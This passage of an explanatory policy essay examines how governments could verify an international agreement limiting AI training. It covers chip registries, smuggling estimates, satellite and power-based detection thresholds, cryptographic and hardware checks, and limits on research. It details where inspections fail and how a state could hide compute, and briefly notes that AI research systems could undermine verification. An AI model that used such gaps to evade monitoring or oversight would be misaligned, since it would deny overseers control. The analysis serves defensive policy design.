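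The chips also don't have to be in one place. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, and researchers keep reducing the amount of data the sites need to exchange. Scher and Thiergart imagine a training run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Even if this cost 30% more than using one site, they think a government that wanted to cheat could easily afford it, so inspectors couldn't check only the largest data centres.

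Home computers are a smaller worry. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that even if the Chinese government could enlist 5 to 10% of the world's computers, it couldn't do so secretly. The post accepts that this might change if production of consumer hardware grew enormously.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. If that growth continued, chips that nobody tracks today would make up only about 40% of the world's total in a year and 16% in two. But an agreement that limited chip production would stop their share from shrinking this way, so the untracked chips would still matter for as long as they worked.

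### What a limit of 10²⁶ operations would mean

Several proposals would limit the number of operations in a training run. Such a limit becomes less useful over time, as shown by a calculation using 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have often used for training. In practice developers might get 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, 10,000 H100s perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would need 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

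Servers with 10,000 H100 chips would draw 10 to 12 megawatts (MW). Koopmanschap and Barten estimate about 10 MW, while Scher and Thiergart estimate about 6 MW for 5,000 chips, or about 12 MW for 10,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology* normally adds 20 to 40% for cooling and other overheads, which would bring the whole site to between 12 and 17 MW, about as much as 11,000 to 15,000 American homes use.

With 100,000 chips, the same run would take 29 days and ten times the power. With 1,000, it would take almost eight years, which is too long to be practical. An agreement that counts operations also has to specify the number format, because chips handle some formats faster than others. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast. At that speed, the 10,000 chips would finish the run in about 146 days.

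The larger problem is that training with 10²⁶ operations will produce a more capable model each year. The table shows what a developer would need to match today's 10²⁶-operation model with a 290-day training run, if algorithms keep improving threefold a year. The last column also assumes that the work new chips do per watt grows 1.6-fold each year. Scher and Thiergart cite both rates. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, and the electricity figures exclude cooling.

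| Years from now | Operations needed | H100-equivalents needed | Power with today's H100s | Power with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 12 MW | 12 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 | 4 MW | 2.5 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,100 | 1.3 MW | 0.5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 370 | 0.4 MW | 0.1 MW |

These rates might not hold under an agreement, which could restrict research on algorithms or deny a cheating state the newest chips. But if the algorithmic rate held, a developer that stayed just under 10²⁶ operations could, after three years, build a model as capable as one that would take 27 times as much computing today. The parties would have to lower the limit repeatedly to keep it meaningful, and monitor smaller sites each time.

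Experts disagree on where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that specify a limit on total training compute. One would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷. The 10,000 chips in the example would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years. The proposal with the lowest limit would also monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

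### Declaring chips and tracing them from the factory

Under a typical proposal, each state would first declare its AI data centres and enter every chip in a registry, with its owner and location. Inspectors would visit and check a random sample of chip identifiers against the registry. Sampling works well when many chips are missing. If 5% of a site's chips were missing, checking 60 at random would reveal the problem about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% were missing, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance of detection. Between visits, cameras and guards at the exits could show whether anyone had moved the chips.

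Scher and Thiergart think that governments could set up a registry and count chips within a year, because neither requires new technology. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) see a precedent in New START, which allowed 18 inspections a year for counting specific weapons. The obstacle is that foreign inspectors would have to enter American and Chinese data centres. Inspectors also cannot use a state's declaration to find chips that the state has left out of it.

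New chips are easier to find, because inspectors can follow each one from fabrication through testing and packaging to its data centre. Most of the factories that matter are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, so a treaty between Washington and Beijing would have to settle who represents them. Inspectors would also need access to factories in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even that would be far more than enough for the training run in the example.

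No government or international body keeps a worldwide registry of AI chips today. The nearest thing is Epoch AI's public estimate of who owns them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to specific companies. About 1.1 million of the others are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI found that five American companies held 71% of the computing power at the end of 2025. A registry could therefore cover most of the world's chips with the help of a few companies, but the rest would be harder to cover.

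Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that its estimate covers who owns the chips, not who uses them, and that most frontier developers rent theirs. The totals are also uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI found a mistake that had inflated the worldwide total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, according to its *Changelog*.

### What smuggling shows about tracing

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether governments can control where AI chips go, and smugglers have got many chips past them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power, and enough for 66 sites like the one in the example.

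The researchers estimated this figure in two ways. First, they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undiscovered cases. Second, they estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how many chips each sold. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. The two methods support each other less than these medians suggest, because they used some of the same reports and the estimate of how much smuggling investigators discover is close to a guess. In the model, that share ranges from 10 to 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

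Earlier estimates were similar but even less certain. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank report, used 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Two cases account for most of the chips in Epoch AI's list. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, much of it to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No court has established what happened to the other 50,000, and they may not have gone to China. Somebody found the gap by comparing a purchase record with an on-site count, which is how a registry is meant to work.

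Customs records can point to possible smuggling without inspections. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the gap isn't proof.

In August this year, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the illegal sale of servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). They called one of the nine, an Nvidia manager, the "central figure" in a scheme involving 130 advanced servers. American officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's own checks on buyers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

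Chip smuggling would probably be less common under an agreement than it is under the export controls. Washington is now trying to keep chips out of China, where selling them is legal. If Beijing joined an agreement, it would have to outlaw unregistered sales, and its police could go after the dealers.

The chips already in China would still make it hard to begin the agreement with an accurate inventory. Beijing would have to declare hundreds of thousands of chips that its companies obtained in breach of American law, and it would be unlikely to do so unless Washington promised not to use the declaration against the buyers or their suppliers.

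### Checking where a chip is

A chip could also help to show where it is. A server in a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the location to a general area, but not to a building. Some governments might prefer this to on-site inspections.

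This method depends on chip makers installing the function and owners keeping the chips connected to the internet, so it misses offline chips and older ones without the function. The answers can also be trusted only if the key is secure. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against the most capable states, and thought in 2024 that better-protected chips would take at least two years. Attaching a separate tamper-proof device to existing chips might be quicker, but somebody would have to find those chips first. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their paper still says that chip makers have not designed current protections to withstand a well-resourced attacker.

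Congress is considering a version of this idea in the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted, such as inspections, statements by companies or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and has nothing from Nvidia in writing, so this is fairly weak evidence. It fits with Scher and Thiergart's view that the basic function is simple but hard to secure.

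In November, negotiators were discussing whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets the department choose the method. If it chooses audits, they need only be "periodic", and an audit the owner expects is much less useful than a surprise one.

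Even a strong location check would cover only chips that leave the United States. The US government could learn something about chips in Malaysia, for example, but China would get no information about chips in Texas. China would also have to trust a function built into American hardware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in one of the company's chips, and Nvidia denied that there were any. For both countries to accept a location check, engineers from each would probably need to be able to examine its design.

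### Searching for sites that nobody declared

A government would also search for undeclared sites that might hold chips missing from the registry. It could do some of this without the other state's permission or help, using what are called national technical means, such as satellites and intelligence. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods of checking compliance with an AI agreement and put five in this group: remote sensing, insiders, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five need access to a site or changes to the chips.

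| Method | Access it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Small sites, and large ones without visible cooling equipment |
| Aircraft and drones | Permission to fly over the area | Much the same, though the pictures are sharper |
| Electricity data | Help from power companies, or espionage | Sites whose demand resembles that of a factory or hospital |
| Customs and bank records | Public trade figures, and the cooperation of banks and other governments | Chips made and sold within one country |
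| Insiders | A safe way for them to make contact | Sites with few staff, and countries where speaking out is too dangerous |
| Inspections of suspect sites | The host state's consent | Sites that nobody suspects |

Wasil and colleagues hope that the methods will cover each other's gaps, and to some extent they should. For example, a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of electricity. But several of the methods work less well on smaller sites, which have less cooling, use less power and employ fewer people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspectors could examine the plans of declared data centres to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants.

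Epoch AI's data centre project shows that a determined group can identify AI data centres and estimate their power from public information. Its researchers look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They then estimate the site's power from the number and size of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, this method gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. They expect a power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

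Epoch AI's data centre project began with 13 large American sites, which had about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Coverage reached 44% across 86 sites by September 2026, according to *AI data centers*, and an estimated 46% on 3 December, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. This is impressive progress for a small organisation without intelligence agents.

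But the researchers usually learn of a site from the news, a permit or the company before they look at pictures of it, and a secret state project would provide none of these leads. As Globaïa's *The Build-out* points out, only three of the 86 sites are in China, which reflects what open sources can confirm rather than where the chips are. China has received about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022. The 46% therefore mostly measures how well outsiders can track companies that aren't hiding, and the figure for a violator is likely to be far lower.

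Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but outsiders can't tell by how much. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the hope that the American government secretly keeps a credible estimate. Secrecy is also a problem for an agreement, because a government that finds a hidden site through a spy may be unable to show anyone the evidence. Satellite pictures are easier to share, which is a good reason to treat them as one independent check among several, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* does.

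### How small a site inspectors could find

Wasil and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, describe methods that governments could use. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten try to work out the size of site at which each method stops working, which the earlier papers leave out. They start from the principle that any concentration of computing power large enough to break an agreement must be under control. This gives inspectors three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, ensuring new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips.

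They sort the measures in eight earlier proposals by task. Fifteen kinds of measure apply to monitored sites, including resident inspectors, cameras, repeat runs of declared work, limits on the connections between chips, licences and remote off-switches. Eleven apply to new chips, such as export controls, production caps, factory inspections and the registry. Only eight are for finding hidden chips, and two of the proposals include none of these.

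Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could manage the first two tasks with measures already proposed. If inspectors can't establish what a monitored site is doing, its operator can cut the power. If they can't track new chips, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. Neither task becomes much harder when a violation needs fewer chips, because inspectors are watching every known chip anyway. This is a claim about technical feasibility. The paper leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles, such as the enormous damage a state would do to its own economy by halting production of AI chips.

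They expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden chips. Their best-known estimate is that satellites can reliably find a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 MW, if nobody has tried to hide it. The estimate relies on spotting cooling towers. Large towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, but the site needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A row of large towers beside such a small building stands out because, in the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

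Smaller data centres are harder to distinguish from ordinary businesses. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Their electricity use is also less distinctive. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, along with millions of other businesses that use a similar amount of power.

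The direct evidence for the 10,000 figure comes from one open-source project, an image classifier by Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample, but the sample included only four below that size, ranging from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, and it missed all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on this single analysis and that more effort or better intelligence might find smaller sites.

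The figure could also be too optimistic. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips yet has no obvious cooling fans outside. Satellite images might therefore not be enough to identify a large AI site, even when nobody is trying to hide it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state actively trying to hide a site could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They call their understanding of concealment very uncertain. They estimate that about a million chips remain unaccounted for worldwide, which they use as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. That estimate relies on a public count, and Epoch AI corrected a mistake of about the same size in April, so the ceiling is at least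 as uncertain as the count.

The paper has other limits that matter for an agreement between rivals. It covers specialised AI chips but not consumer hardware. It assumes that somebody carries out the three tasks properly, and doesn't explain how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was policing its own companies. It also doesn't consider what should happen after inspectors detect a violation.

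In the example, governments would have little time to rely on satellite detection. The 10,000-chip training run would be at the edge of what satellites can find today. A year later, an equally capable run would need about 3,300 chips, which is in the size range where Clymer's classifier missed every site. Two years after that, such a run would need a few hundred chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracing works for new chips, inspectors only have to search for chips made before the agreement began. Governments could make that search smaller by registering chips at the factory now, before they agree on any limits. A domestic registry would reveal nothing to a rival until the government chose to share it.

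## Checking what AI developers do without exposing their secrets

Once inspectors have located a data centre, they still have to find out what its chips are doing. Those chips also hold the developer's most valuable secrets: its model weights, training methods and customer data. An inspector with enough access to rule out a forbidden training run might also be able to steal the model.

### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

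Arms control has had the same problem for a century. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit weapons, even though weapons are expensive and two rivals should usually be able to find a deal that leaves both better off than an arms race. Fear of secret cheating is the standard explanation, but it can't be the whole one, because a state that wants to prove its honesty could let the other side inspect it.

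Coe and Vaynman's own explanation concerns a state that might arm and a rival that monitors it:

1. Without a deal, the state arms, and the rival may respond with an arms race or a war.
2. A deal saves both of them these costs, and the rival can use part of the savings to reward restraint.
3. The state will still cheat if it has a good enough chance of succeeding before the rival notices. Monitoring therefore has to reach a minimum quality, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.
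4. If the rival's satellites and spies are good enough, the deal needs no inspections. Otherwise the state has to let inspectors in.
5. Inspectors may learn things that would help the rival in a conflict. If they learn too much, the rival gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. The state foresees this and refuses to open up that far. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement.
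6. A deal is possible only if some level of openness is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe.

The transparency requirement has a formula. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, the state complies when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, S is what the deal saves, G is the gain from arming successfully instead of being punished, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. The rival then has to detect at least 38% of attempts. If the gain rises to 50, it has to detect 88%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a decisive lead in AI would be hard to police: the bigger the prize, the better the monitoring has to be.

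In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle to a deal is the other information that inspectors see.

Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and inspectors who questioned the office's staff could have learned how to get past his guards. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and invaded in 2003.

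Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards. They didn't limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and Britain feared that inspections would reveal how poorly prepared its defences were. Finding AI data centres is a bit like counting battleships, but checking what they do is more like inspecting an aircraft factory.

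Historians also blame domestic politics for failed arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks object mainly because no inspection acceptable to both sides would satisfy them. That seems plausible for the Cold War, though the two explanations are hard to separate. The theory fits AI uncomfortably well, because Coe and Vaynman expect the dilemma to be worst where other secrets are close to the thing being inspected, and a frontier model is itself secret.

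### A detector that counted warheads

Negotiators can sometimes design an inspection that reveals less. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American negotiators had first proposed inspections at any time and place, but they concluded that they couldn't accept these on American soil, and the final treaty provided for narrower inspections.

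The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and the Americans worried that some canisters might contain an SS-20. Opening every canister would have exposed the SS-25, a modern missile that the treaty didn't cover.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the solution. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited a base for each type of missile and measured the fast neutrons coming through the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. At later inspections, the Americans set up their detector outside each canister while the Soviets watched. If a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50%, the Soviets had to open the canister. The Americans could also pick one canister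 at random to be opened, whatever its reading.

The detector only had to show whether a canister held one warhead or three, so a tolerance of 50% was good enough. The Americans saw inside only one missile per visit. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that this was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has nothing comparable to the detector, which measured a physical quantity that experts on both sides could check against an objective standard. Research into the inner workings of AI models hasn't produced evidence that experts would universally accept. They are right about dangerous behaviour, since no meter can show whether a model will obey its operators. But a data centre gives off physical signals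 about its work, such as power use and network traffic. A detector may therefore be much better suited to answering a narrow question like "is this site training a model?" than "is this model safe?"

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

On 24 November 2026, a group of researchers that included Chinese and American scholars published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). They want governments to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing with officials and companies. Methods from other research fit fairly well under these three headings.

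Oversight relies on outside auditors, who read a developer's records of its training runs and tests, interview staff, watch some of the tests and report what they find. Both governments have to trust the auditors to be honest and discreet, and the auditors have to trust that the records are complete. This approach discloses the most, because auditors can remember the training code they read. It is also the most mature. American regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, although those inspectors work for the plant's own government. Most AI oversight doesn't go even that far. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that European, American and Chinese rules have developers report on their own systems, and that this doesn't replace outside verification.

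Proof replaces some of this trust with mathematics. Harack and colleagues describe how it could work:

1. The developer's computers turn a file, such as a model's weights, into a short string called a cryptographic commitment, and the developer gives the string to the rival.
2. The string doesn't reveal the file, but it prevents the developer from later substituting a different one.
3. The developer loads the file into a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
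4. Computers there confirm that the file matches the string and run the agreed test.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

In principle, the rival learns only whether the model passed. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, points out that such techniques draw on decades of work in cryptography. But both sides would have to trust the neutral data centre and the test program. The developer will want to read the program to check for a hidden purpose, while the rival will want to keep some of the questions secret so that the developer can't train its model to pass. Some leading AI chips already have the features needed for confidential computing, which lets parties compute on private data and see only the results. Designing a neutral data centre that two rivals would trust is still a research problem.

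Infrastructure-based checks use equipment in the data centre, such as special functions in the chips, devices on the network cables and power meters. Engineers from both sides inspect, install and seal the equipment, then compare its records with the work the developer declared. The records could reveal nearly everything if they left the building in readable form, so most designs keep them encrypted or locked up on site. Each side also has to trust the hardware. That is especially hard for advanced chips because, as Harack and colleagues explain, nobody can check a finished chip's entire structure without destroying it. Power meters and network devices are simpler, and the two countries could make them together with older technology. The equipment ranges from ordinary electricity meters to chip functions that nobody has built.

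None of the three methods works well alone. A proof can show that a particular file passed a test, but not that the data centre runs that file. Network records can confirm that the file is running at known sites, and only people are likely to reveal a site that neither method covers.

### Telling inference from training

Suppose an agreement allowed companies to keep serving their existing models but banned them from training new ones. Training and serving use the same chips in different ways. In training, the chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights and share the adjustments across the whole cluster. Serving a model, also called inference, leaves the weights unchanged, and a small group of chips can usually answer a request on its own.

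Power use and network traffic give a rough indication of whether a data centre is training AI. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software using these signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those results came from cloud data centres with cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the software against uncooperative ones. Even with an honest operator, if the software misjudged 5% of permitted jobs, a site running 1,000 of them a day would produce 50 false alarms daily. These signals are more useful for deciding where to look than for proving a violation.

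Chips could supply more detail. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations and tracks its memory use and communication with other chips, but these counters are designed for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary. A more secure chip would keep a signed record of the code it ran. A trusted computer could check that record while the developer's secrets stayed encrypted.

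*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres. Devices called network taps copy the traffic between machines, and the system immediately makes a cryptographic commitment to the copy so nobody can alter it later. Inspectors then choose random samples, and computers with no outside connection check them against the declared work. According to the paper, the evidence could identify each pass of data through a model and link it to a particular machine and time. The system could therefore show whether a site was training or serving a model, and whether it served only approved models.

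Checking a sample usually means running the work again. For inference, a trusted computer runs the declared model on the same request and compares the answers. Small differences are normal because chips don't always perform calculations in the same order, so the parties have to control this variation or agree on a tolerance. For training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals. The trusted computer starts from one copy, repeats the declared training and checks that the result matches the next copy.

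Inspectors could check a developer's declarations by re-running a random sample of its computing work. If a developer divided a year's work into 10,000 equal parts and 1% of its declarations were false, re-running 300 random parts would expose at least one false declaration about 95% of the time. That would add 3% to the computing bill. The parties would also need to know that the developer had declared all the work its chips did. Power meters can help with that, but a meter accurate to within 5% could miss undeclared work on as many as 500 chips at a site with 10,000.

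Newer training methods blur the distinction between training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. An inspector who looked only at the pattern of activity could easily mistake training for inference, or the reverse. Checking whether the weights are changing would be better, but it requires commitments and samples as well as meters.

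A ban on training may also be too narrow. A company could comply and still have thousands of AI agents designing its next model, because their work would be inference rather than training. To regulate that work, inspectors would need to know what the agents were working on, which is far more sensitive information than whether the weights changed.

### Six layers of evidence

No single check is reliable enough, so researchers propose combining several. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and identified six "layers" of verification for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Each layer, if fully built, would have to establish four things: that a developer's models and outputs came from the process it declared, that the models have the required properties, that known data centres did no undeclared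 work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side distrusts |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices copy traffic between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
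| Analog sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and trusted computers re-run samples | Needs new sensors and probably a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately, with protection and rewards | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
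| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Adversarial, and hard for anyone else to check |

The three layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation. The three technical layers could probably be bypassed until researchers solve problems such as building tamper-proof enclosures and checking that a chip matches its published design.

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", and the chance of catching a violation depends heavily on whether that is true. If each layer had a 40% chance of catching a violation, six fully independent layers would catch it about 95% of the time. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three human ones, the figure would be only 64%. Some layers do seem likely to fail together. Both the taps and the sensors need a trusted cluster to analyse their data, and a project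 with a few very loyal staff would be hard to detect through either whistleblower programmes or interviews. Six layers are still better than one, but governments should test how often they fail together before relying on their combined detection rate.

Baker and colleagues also stress that a verification system is only as good as its weakest part. Perfect records from every declared data centre wouldn't help detect a violation at an undeclared one.

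### How long the tools would take

Harack and colleagues wrote the more optimistic of the two main assessments of how ready these methods are. They assume that future AI will need fewer chips, that developers will be able to spread training across small sites, and that armed forces will use AI for secret work. Even so, they conclude that governments, which can't yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres, could do so after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within "a few years". States could already verify an agreement to pool their resources in a joint AI project, because members of a shared institution can see what it does. Verification of AI in weapons is very limited now and would remain limited.

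Harack and colleagues estimate that devices outside the chips, such as those for recording network traffic, might at best take several months of focused work to design, build and install. New functions inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to produce the new chips in large numbers and the old ones would stay in use. Harack and colleagues acknowledge many open questions about how costly and difficult it would be to record traffic on a large scale, and a working system would need more than a few devices. They also say that without political will, AI computing will stay largely unverifiable.

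Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, is more sceptical. It covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" means that engineers still have work to do but need no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that it is only a concept. The five monitoring mechanisms come out as follows:

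| Mechanism | Rating | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Omits chips that developers own themselves |
| Software that recognises training | Currently deployable with cooperative operators, near-term with others | No systematic tests against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Needs coordination between cloud companies |
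| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Counters inside chips that measure AI work | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

The methods that are ready mostly suit a government supervising its own companies. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most, including secure counters and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that checking functions built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to reach enough chips. Over those five and a half to eight years, China may well start making many more of its own advanced chips. AI could shorten the design work, but it would speed up the replacement of millions of chips less.

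The two assessments disagree less than their timetables suggest, because Harack and colleagues get their shorter timetable mainly by avoiding new chips, while the longest delays in Ansari's come from requiring them. Governments that want verification this decade should probably concentrate on equipment they can add to existing data centres.

Ansari also suggests that the hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is how the IAEA's nuclear safeguards work. A broken seal would give inspectors a reason to demand an explanation, even though it wouldn't show what the developer had done. This only helps if the parties have agreed beforehand what happens when the explanation is poor.

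### When the forbidden activity is research

Limits on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve, so some researchers want an agreement to restrict research into better algorithms too. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how anyone could check compliance with such a restriction, but leaves open which research it should cover.

The main difficulty is that researchers can develop useful algorithmic advances with little computing power. Scher cites a study of the advances behind two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations in total. A single server with eight H100s, working at the 40% efficiency typical of training, could perform that many operations in less than four days, and satellites have trouble finding even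 sites a thousand times larger.

Two facts make the problem less hopeless. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need enough chips to be noticed. Also, Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI research, few enough for governments to identify most of them. If the research became illegal, most would probably stop. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he calls this speculative.

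Scher lists 28 mechanisms, eight of them for uncovering secret projects. These eight include rewards for whistleblowers, asylum for their families, interviews and international search warrants. One model for the rewards is a US financial regulator that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The precedent for surprise inspections is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The host can't refuse, but no member has ever used this right, which weakens the precedent.

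Another 12 mechanisms apply to companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would have to declare themselves. Auditors could work at these companies full-time, and several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way. An AI system could read all the company's code and report only suspected violations, so that no foreign inspector had to see the rest. Somebody would have to make sure that this system read everything and judged it well. Of the remaining mechanisms, five check how developers use declared chips, and three are meant to stop the spread of algorithms, data and AI systems that can do research on their own.

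Those AI research systems could undermine the verification scheme. Inspectors can interview human scientists, who may feel morally obliged to report violations. AI research systems are easy to copy, and small ones may run on home computers. However, governments can monitor everything an AI system writes without invading anyone's privacy, at least when it runs on declared chips.

Restrictions on research seem much harder to verify than limits on large training runs. Checking them would also intrude more on people than on machines. Scher's list includes lie detectors, sting operations and software that watches researchers' computers. A government might tolerate foreign meters in a data centre and still refuse to let foreign officials question its scientists.

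### What a rival could confirm about human control

Duties to keep humans in control of AI are easier to check when they concern a particular event. For example, Beijing or Washington might want to confirm that a developer in the other country tested a model, that a monitor was running, and that a person could have stopped the system.

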